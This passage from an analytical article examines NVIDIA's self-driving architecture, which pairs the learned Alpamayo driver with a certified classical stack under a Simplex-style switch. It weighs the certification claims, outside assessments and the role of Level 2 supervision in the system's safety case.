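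Those details would determine whether the Simplex proof applies. The evaluator would need to test whether the classical stack can still recover, because confidence alone would not be enough. NVIDIA may have built such a test, but Huang did not describe one.

The classical stack is also much more complex than the baseline controller in the original Simplex idea. Huang said that NVIDIA built it to be fully traceable, which took six or seven years. It has to perceive the road and plan a route through traffic, so its own safety case must be large. But it lets the car continue its journey after a switch, whereas a simpler baseline controller could only stop it.

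NVIDIA's Huang told his audience that every line of code in the system was safety certified, and the company calls the classical perception and planning stack "safety-certified". Even if both statements are accurate, certifying the code does not verify the learned driver, because a neural network's behaviour depends mostly on its parameters. Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the version of Alpamayo released to researchers has 10 billion parameters.

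Kani, in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*, gives more detail about what outside bodies assessed. He is the NVIDIA vice president responsible for its automotive business, so this is also a company account:

| Subject | Assessment | Relevance to switching |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering process for chips, platform and software | TÜV SÜD certified it under ISO 21434 | Concerns cybersecurity |
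| DriveOS 6.0, the operating system | Conforms to ISO 26262 at level D, according to NVIDIA | Supports the software that runs on it |
| DRIVE AV | Passed TÜV Rheinland's assessment against UN requirements for complex electronic systems | Concerns the driving software itself, but Kani gives no findings about the switch |
| The whole car | Euro NCAP's best performer of 2025, among 49 models tested | Measures crash protection and driver assistance |

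The TÜV Rheinland assessment is the most relevant of these. It shows that an outside body accepted a system containing both stacks in that assessment, but not how much the classical stack contributed to the result or whether a shield would have done as well. A good result in Euro NCAP's tests, which include automatic emergency braking and lane keeping, is evidence of how the car behaves in those tests, not of its internal architecture.

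The human driver also makes approval easier. Mercedes-Benz chief executive Ola Källenius described the system in the CLA as "a very sophisticated level two system", according to Constellation Research. At level 2, the driver must supervise the car at all times and correct its mistakes, so the manufacturer doesn't have to show that the evaluator and the classical stack would keep the car safe on their own.

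Mercedes-Benz has since adopted the same pairing for a new S-Class. NVIDIA calls the car's architecture "L4-ready", which describes a goal and does not mean that it has been approved for level 4. At level 4, no supervising driver would notice if the evaluator left Alpamayo in control for too long, so the safety case would have to show that the system switches in time without a driver's help.
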